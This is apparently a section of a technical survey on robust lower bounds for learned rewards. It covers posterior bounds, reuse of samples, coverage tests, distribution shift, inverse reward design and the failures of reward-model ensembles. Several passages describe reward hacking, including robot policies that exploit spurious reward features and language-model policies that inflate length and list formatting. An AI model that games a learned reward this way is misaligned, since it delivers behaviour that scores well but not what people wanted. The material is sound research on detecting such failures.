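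A wrong posterior removes this protection. Suppose the seventh hypothesis actually has a probability of 50%, and the policy that fails under it returns 11 instead of 10 under every other hypothesis. A policy picked at random still has a false bound only 5% of the time, but an engineer who picks the policy with the highest bound gets one whose bound is false half the time. We should expect such coincidences, because an optimizer can gain by doing badly under hypotheses to which the posterior gives little probability. If the posterior is wrong about one of them, the optimized policy is more likely than an arbitrary one to do badly as a result. The Beam Rider policy that received a higher bound than a much better player had been trained on a reward from the same posterior, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

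### Reusing the samples

Even an exact posterior can give a false bound if the engineer uses the same finite set of samples to choose the policy and to evaluate it. Brown and colleagues note that when the posterior is continuous, BROIL's objective is a sample average approximation, which replaces the full distribution with the samples. The optimizer favours policies that do well on those samples, partly by luck.

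In an extreme case, 1,000 policies have independent returns, each normally distributed over the posterior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Every policy then has a true CVaR of −2.06 at the 5% level. The highest estimated CVaR among them is typically about −1.9 with 2,000 samples and about −0.5 with 20, the number that Javed and colleagues kept.

The effect is limited when the policies' returns are correlated, as they are for real policies, or when the reward is linear with few features. The problem reappears when there are many features. If the reward has 64 features and the engineer keeps 20 weight vectors, the policy's feature counts could change in at least 44 independent directions without affecting any of the 20 returns, so the optimizer can't detect risk in those directions.

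The remedy is to draw fresh posterior samples after choosing the policy and use them to compute the bound, with the binomial margin described earlier. Because these samples did not influence the choice, they test this policy as fairly as any other. Ideally they come from a new chain with a different starting point. The evaluation takes little compute when rewards are linear, and the gap between the old and new CVaR shows how much of the apparent performance was luck. If the engineer dislikes the result and optimizes again, the next evaluation needs another fresh set.

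Drawing more samples doesn't correct a wrong $\beta$, overcounted preferences, a bad prior or a missing feature, because the new samples come from the same mistaken posterior. Getting the same bound from a million new samples shows only that the estimate is stable.

### Testing coverage

The coverage of a bound is how often it turns out to be true. An engineer can measure it in simulation, where the true reward is known:

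1. Draw a reward from the prior.
2. Simulate the demonstrations or preferences of a person with that reward, using the assumed model of behaviour.
3. Run the whole method on this evidence, including the choice of policy, and compute the bound.
4. Check whether the policy's true return is below the bound.
5. Repeat many times and count the violations.

With an exact posterior, a 95% bound should fail in at most 5% of simulated trials, apart from chance variation. In 200 trials, that means about 10 failures or fewer, with a standard deviation of about 3. Many more failures would point to a fault in the code, the sampler or the reuse of samples. This test can't detect a wrong model of the person, because the simulation uses the same model, so the engineer repeats it with simulated people who behave differently from the model.

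The ten-question example is small enough to calculate exactly. The engineer assumes $\beta = 1$ and picks the policy that most of the answers favour, which returns 10 if the favoured hypothesis is true and −10 if not. The 95% bound is 10 when at least seven answers agree, and −10 otherwise:

| Simulated person | How often the bound is 10 | Violations, all trials | Violations when the bound is 10 |
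|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, as assumed | 74% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| β = 0.2 | 37% | 10% | 28% |
| β = 1, but a 15% chance of reversing every question | 74% | 11% | 16% |

The last column matters most to an engineer who deploys a policy only when its bound is good. For the person with $\beta = 0.2$, the overall violation rate looks moderate because the bound is often −10, which can't be false. The person in the last row is harder to detect. Their answers produce a good bound exactly as often as those of the person the engineer assumed, so the engineer can't tell from the answers that anything is wrong.

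A coverage test should report how tight the bounds are as well as how often they are false. If the engineer assumed $\beta = 0.2$, the bound would be −10 in every trial. It would never be false, but it would be too loose to be useful.

Published tests of this kind use small simulated tasks. The bounds of Brown and Niekum and of Trinh and colleagues held at least as often as their stated confidence level required when the simulated person behaved roughly as assumed, but failed too often once the person made enough unexpected mistakes. Bajgar and colleagues report coverage for the rewards of single states, so their figures don't show how often a bound on a policy's return holds.

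A partial coverage test is feasible for Atari games. An engineer could draw a weight vector from the prior, use it to simulate a ranking of the 12 existing recordings, and run Bayesian REX to bound the returns of a few saved policies. At about five minutes per run, 200 trials would take around 17 hours on a laptop. Simulating one noisy ranking and expanding it into 66 pairs would also test the overcounting. Testing the effect of optimization would take far longer, because each trial would need its own policy trained on 50 million frames.

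## Whether the bounds hold in new states and environments

The coverage tests in the previous section simulate different people in the same environment. A deployed robot also faces distribution shift, a difference between the situations that informed the posterior and those the robot acts in. Even in the same environment, the policy may visit states that nobody demonstrated or compared. The environment may also change, so that actions have different effects or features that used to occur together no longer do. Or the robot may encounter something that the reward model has no feature for.

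### A delivery robot and a carpet

Suppose a robot's reward depends on how many parcels it delivers and how often it crosses a carpet. The two weights have independent normal posteriors. The weight on deliveries has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.01. The demonstrations came from a building without carpets, so the weight on carpet still follows its prior, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For a policy with $\mu_d$ deliveries and $\mu_c$ carpet crossings, the 5% quantile of the return is

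$$\mu_d - 1.645\sqrt{0.01\,\mu_d^2 + \mu_c^2}.$$

Ten deliveries without crossing carpet give a bound of 8.36. If the robot also crosses carpet five times, the bound falls to 1.61. The mean return is 10 in both cases, so the bound falls, as it should, only because the posterior leaves the reward for carpet uncertain.

If the embedding has no carpet feature, the $\mu_c$ term disappears and the bound stays at 8.36 no matter how often the robot crosses the carpet. Suppose its muddy wheels ruin the carpet, so that the true weights are 1 and −3 and the true return is −5. Looking further into the tail does not reveal the problem, because the CVaR at a 5% tail fraction also stays at 7.94.

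The bound of 1.61 is also false if the true weight is −3, because the prior gives a weight that low a probability of only about 0.1%. An engineer can fix this with a wider prior. With a standard deviation of 3 for carpet, the bound would be −14.7. But no prior over the weights helps when the feature is missing.

A change in the environment's dynamics mostly affects the feature counts. If a polished floor makes the robot slide onto the carpet five times, the old posterior is still usable, but the engineer has to measure the counts again, or the bound will stay at 8.36.

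When features that always occurred together in the evidence can occur separately in a new environment, the bound depends on how well the posterior represents uncertainty about their individual weights. Suppose a customer presses a button after every delivery, so the evidence contains equal numbers of deliveries and presses. The evidence can then determine only the sum of the reward weights for deliveries and presses. If both weights have standard normal priors and the evidence puts their sum at 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the bound on the return from ten deliveries with ten presses is 8.36. Now suppose the robot can reach the button in a new building and presses it ten times without delivering anything. Its mean return is 5, but the bound is −6.66, because the posterior still includes rewards under which pressing is worthless or harmful. A method that had attributed all the reward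 to presses would have given the same behaviour a bound of 8.36.

### Inverse reward design

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) aim to keep this kind of uncertainty. They treat a reward function that an engineer wrote by hand as a proxy, which is evidence about the reward the engineer wants but may differ from it. In their example, an engineer tunes a robot's reward on a map of dirt paths and grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward has no penalty for it, and a robot that optimizes this reward as written drives through lava to reach its target.

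The method assumes that a designer tends to write proxies that lead to good behaviour, judged by the true reward, in the training environment. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the robot's feature counts when it optimizes the proxy $\tilde w$ there. The posterior over the true weights is

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\,P(w),$$

where $\beta$ is the designer's reliability and $Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. The training map has no lava, so the lava count is zero under every proxy. The weight on lava therefore drops out of both the numerator and $Z(w)$, and if the prior treats the weights as independent, its posterior equals its prior. The weight on carpet in the example above is uncertain for the same reason.

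Computing $Z(w)$ exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One plans for a random sample of proxies. The other has the robot optimize the proxy in the training environment, treat the resulting behaviour as $\beta$ demonstrations, and run maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning on them.

The robot then samples weight vectors from the posterior and chooses the trajectory with the highest reward under the worst of them. This is maxmin over the samples. The same posterior would also work with CVaR, and Brown and colleagues list it as a possible input to BROIL. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that choosing the worst vector separately at each step was much more robust than choosing it once for the whole trajectory. Their explanation is that a sample then only has to capture the worst case for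 one type of terrain, instead of every type at once.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because arbitrary offsets in the sampled rewards affect the result. Subtracting the training environment's feature counts worked best, and this resembles baseline regret. Subtracting the starting state's features instead encourages the robot to stay where it is when the sampled rewards disagree strongly.

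They tested the method on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps contained 5% lava. The measure was the share of runs in which the robot entered lava, in four versions of the task:

- Lava had its own indicator feature, which was never active in training.
- Two sensors agreed about every terrain in training, but in the test, lava looked like grass to one and like the target to the other.
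- The robot observed only 50 numbers per cell, drawn from a different Gaussian distribution for each terrain. A linear regression on 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target supplied the proxy.
- The robot observed the same 50 numbers, but the proxy used the output of a classifier that recognized only dirt, grass and target.

The robot reliably avoided lava with indicator features and did about as well with raw observations. The result with raw observations makes sense because the average observations of three terrains span at most three of the 50 dimensions, so training gives little information about the reward along the others. Lava will usually differ from the familiar terrains along some of those other dimensions, and its reward then varies across the samples.

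Every method did much worse with the classifier. It has to assign each lava cell to a familiar terrain, and on most maps it is likely to mistake at least one for the target. Inference is also harder because the proxy's behaviour now depends on the observations through a nonlinear step, which the linear reward hypotheses have to approximate.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method fails if no reward hypothesis is close to the true reward, for example if the robot describes terrain by its red, green and blue colour values. Suppose lava is pure red, grass is pure green and the target is yellow, which is red plus green. Any linear reward gives the target the sum of the rewards for lava and grass. If the engineer wants negative rewards for lava and grass but a positive one for the target, no posterior over these weights contains that reward.

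The robot also avoids new things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that it will need to ask the designer about these things. They did not test the method with human designers.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate proxy for each of several training environments, then multiplies their likelihoods. If one of those environments contains lava, its proxy can provide evidence about the true reward for lava. Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the designer writes each proxy independently. If she copies most of one proxy into the next, the posterior becomes too narrow, as it does when Bayesian REX counts one ranking as 66 judgements. The method also plans with the posterior mean, so it is no longer cautious about anything missing from the training environments. *Active Inverse Reward Design*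 (2018) and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also build on the original method and still need a prior that includes the true reward.

### Causal confusion

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied how rewards learned from preferences fail in three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient and scratching an itch. They generated 52,326 preferences from a known true reward, which is the number of pairs that 324 trajectories can form. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward. In each pair of numbers below, the policy trained on the learned reward comes first:

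| Task | Accuracy on held-out preferences | Return under the learned reward | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

The learned reward predicted new preferences well but led to bad policies. In every task, it gave the bad policy a higher return than the good one, so poor optimization can't explain the result.

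Tien and colleagues attribute the failures to causal confusion, in which the learned reward depends on features that accompanied good behaviour in the data without making it good. In the reaching task, high speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the robot folded its arm and spun far faster than in any recording. In the feeding task, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front in nearly all the recordings. The learned reward relied on the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of the distance between them, so moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head scored higher than feeding the patient.

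Held-out preferences don't reveal such errors because they come from the same kinds of trajectories as the training data. Let $\epsilon$ be the average absolute error of the learned reward per recorded step. If a policy visits no state more than $C$ times as often as it appears in the recordings, the learned reward's average error per step under that policy is at most $C\epsilon$. If this holds for both the learned policy and the best policy, the learned policy earns at most $2C\epsilon$ less true reward per step than the best policy.

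This guarantee is weak when $C$ is large. Suppose the learned reward is exact except in one state, where it is +10 instead of −10. If that state makes up 0.1% of the recorded steps, the average error is only 0.02. A policy that stays there has $C = 1{,}000$ and earns −10 per step, even if a better policy could earn +1. If the recordings never include the state, the measured error is zero and the guarantee puts no limit on the loss.

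The experiments with noisy preferences show the same mismatch between error and performance. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data. Tien and colleagues also found that rewards learned from noisy preferences were closer to the true reward on the training data than rewards learned from error-free preferences, but further from it in the states that the trained policies visited.

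One experiment tested the effect of a missing feature by hiding the position of the food in the feeding task. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time without this information. A policy trained on a learned reward succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model's inputs included the food's position, but only 4% of the time when they didn't. In the latter case, the robot brought the spoon close to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way.

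Tien and colleagues did not compute a posterior, so they did not test whether a lower bound would have detected these failures. In a linear model, detection depends on how narrow the posterior on the spurious weight is. Suppose the weight on arm speed has a posterior mean of 0.05 and a policy accumulates 1,000 units of speed. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the 5% quantile of the speed term is −32, which is a clear warning. If it is 0.02, the quantile is +17, and spinning faster raises the bound without limit. If the model can't represent the true reward exactly, more preferences of the same kind may narrow the posterior around a spurious positive weight. The high bound for doing nothing in Seaquest was a similar failure.

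### Separating causes from correlates

Recent papers describe attempts to remove spurious features from the reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) connects the problem to the video game CoinRun, in which the coin was always on the right during training, so agents could learn to run right instead of getting the coin. No number of comparisons between such runs would distinguish the two goals.

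In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) ask people to explain their preferences in words, such as "avoids collisions". The learned reward can then depend mainly on the stated reason, which can carry over to other tasks. They report up to 1.5 times the baselines' reward accuracy under distribution shift, and up to twice the baselines' policy performance in new tasks. This approach requires people to know and state their real reasons.

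For language models, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) distinguishes attributes that determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy, from spurious ones, such as length and formatting. It points out that correlations with spurious attributes may vary from one data set to another. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the network's representation into causal and non-causal parts and trains the reward to ignore the non-causal part. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, its method can recover the underlying variables free of spurious correlations, and tests the method on synthetic and text data.

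A reward that ignores attributes the person doesn't care about should transfer better. But if an engineer removes an attribute and then computes a posterior over the rest, the posterior doesn't account for the chance that the removal was a mistake. If the engineer removed length and the person did care about it, the bound would fail as in the carpet example.

### Errors that every ensemble member shares

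Ensembles are the most common way to estimate a language-model reward's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026). An ensemble can detect a shift only if its members disagree on the shifted inputs. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* with human preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model.

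The 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate on held-out preferences. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But optimizing a policy against them revealed disagreements in their scores. When two reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

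Reward models with the same pretraining agreed more, partly because they made the same mistakes. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining therefore worked better. In one summarization test, a larger reward model preferred the summaries selected with these ensembles to the original model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models. The reward hypotheses in Bayesian last-layer methods, including Bayesian REX, all share one embedding, so they may also share mistakes.

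Even different pretraining did not stop the members of each ensemble from all rewarding the same changes in the outputs. As training continued, the share of helpful-assistant answers in list format rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers.

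A cautious rule for combining an ensemble's scores can't correct an error that every member makes. If five reward models all score a list too high, the mean, minimum and CVaR of their scores will be too high as well. In Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, the mean was usually the best rule or close to it.

They suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Dropout may have the same problem. An engineer also needs an independent check, because in their evaluations a language model that had not seen the preference data detected more reward hacking than the large reward model trained on it.

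*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also notes that some failures affect every member of an ensemble. It cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error. Choosing new comparisons by that uncertainty did no better than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving attributed this partly to the members' shared pretrained model.

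Other uncertainty estimates can also fail on unfamiliar responses. *RewardUQ* describes reward models that predict both a mean and a variance for each response, where the variance represents noise in people's judgements. People may judge an unfamiliar kind of response very consistently, so low noise doesn't mean that the model can predict their judgements accurately. Hahami and colleagues stress that a penalty for uncertainty is only as good as the posterior behind it. They recommend training with scoring rules that preserve how confident the annotators were. That should improve calibration on familiar responses, but doesn't guarantee it on the unusual responses that optimization produces.

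### What the remedies assume

Eisenstein and colleagues recommend research on uncertainty estimates that explicitly account for distance from the preference data. Gaussian processes, a standard example, assume that similar inputs have similar rewards, so the posterior is narrow near the data and returns to the prior far away. This can keep an optimizer from exploiting confident extrapolation, but the bound in a new state then depends almost entirely on the prior. The distance must also reflect differences that affect reward. If a network gives lava and dirt the same embedding, the distance between them is zero.

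Adding features reduces the chance that something is missing, but it makes the bound looser. Suppose the delivery robot encounters several unfamiliar features five times each, and their weights are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The bound is 1.61 with one such feature, −6.5 with four and −16.1 with ten, even if none of them matters to the person. Tien and colleagues found that irrelevant inputs could also make a learned reward worse. In the reaching task, performance fell almost linearly with the number of such inputs. Adding a single relevant feature worked better in the scratching task, where the feature indicated whether the robot had completed a scratch. The reward model already had the information needed to calculate this feature but had not learned it.

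Brown and colleagues say that their Atari bounds are safe only if the pre-trained features are good, the sampler mixes quickly and the preferences are accurate. They leave detecting a missing feature to future work.

Importance weighting corrects for states that are more common in deployment than in the evidence. It assumes that the evidence includes every relevant state, that the engineer knows how much more common each one has become, and that the person would still judge the same state in the same way. The correction can also make the estimate much less precise. If the new policy spends half its time in states that make up 1% of 1,000 independent records, the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 40 records.

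Conformal methods apply a similar correction to a prediction bound. The engineer collects calibration cases with known true results, measures how much the predictions exceeded those results, and subtracts a margin from new predictions that would have covered nearly all of those errors. If new cases come from the same distribution, a 95% bound holds in at least 95% of them on average, even if the prior or the reward model is wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues cite a version by Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) that weights each case by how much more common cases like it have become. With 99 calibration cases of weight 1 and a new case of weight 10, the new case has about 9% of the total weight. This is more than 5%, so the method returns no finite 95% bound. That is an appropriate warning, but the engineer must already know the weight to get it. Calibration also requires true results, which for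 a learned reward means asking people to judge how well policies performed.

*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) derives an error bound for recommendation systems that grows with the difference between the correlations in training and those in deployment. Calculating the bound before deployment requires information about the new environment that is often unavailable.

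Another remedy limits how far the policy departs from the demonstrations. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, and the policy's distribution over states and actions is within a total variation distance of 0.05 of the demonstrator's, the policy earns at most 0.1 less per step than the demonstrator. This holds even if the reward depends on a feature missing from the model, as long as the engineer measures the distance in real states and not in the embedding. The baseline-regret version of BROIL discourages departures only along features whose weights are uncertain, so it doesn't protect against a missing feature.

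The KL penalty used for language models limits how far the policy moves from the reference model. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that people may have compared responses from a different model, in which case the penalty doesn't keep the policy close to the preference data. In robot tasks, Tien and colleagues tried a penalty based on a learned estimate of the KL divergence from the training data. Performance got worse because the policy could exploit errors in the estimate as well as in the reward.

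The robot can also abstain by stopping, asking a person or switching to a trusted policy. This requires a safe fallback, which a car in fast traffic may not have, and a way to detect unfamiliar situations. A rule that abstains whenever the bound is low would not stop the delivery robot at the carpet, because the bound there is still 8.36. Detection therefore has to use the raw observations or other information that the reward features don't contain.

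### Which guarantees survive

The table gives the conditions under which each guarantee survives:

| Guarantee | New states in the same environment | Changed dynamics or correlations | Feature the model can't represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior bound | Survives if the prior and likelihood are right | Survives if they are right and the engineer measures the feature counts again | Fails if the feature affects the return |
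| Importance-weighted or conformal bound | Survives if the evidence covers the states and the weights are right | Survives if the weights account for the whole change and people's judgements stay the same | Fails if the feature never occurred in the evidence |
| Limit on departure, measured in real states | Limits the loss relative to the demonstrator | Limits the loss only relative to what the demonstrator would do in the new environment | Also limits only the relative loss, but for any bounded reward |
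| Abstaining | Works if the detector notices the new states and the fallback is safe | Works if the detector monitors transitions and correlations as well as single states | Works if the feature is visible in the detector's inputs |

Limiting how far the robot departs from the demonstrator's behavior doesn't require a correct reward model, a novelty detector or calibration cases with known true results. But it allows little improvement over the demonstrator, and it doesn't prevent the robot from crossing the carpet with muddy wheels if the demonstrator would have done the same.
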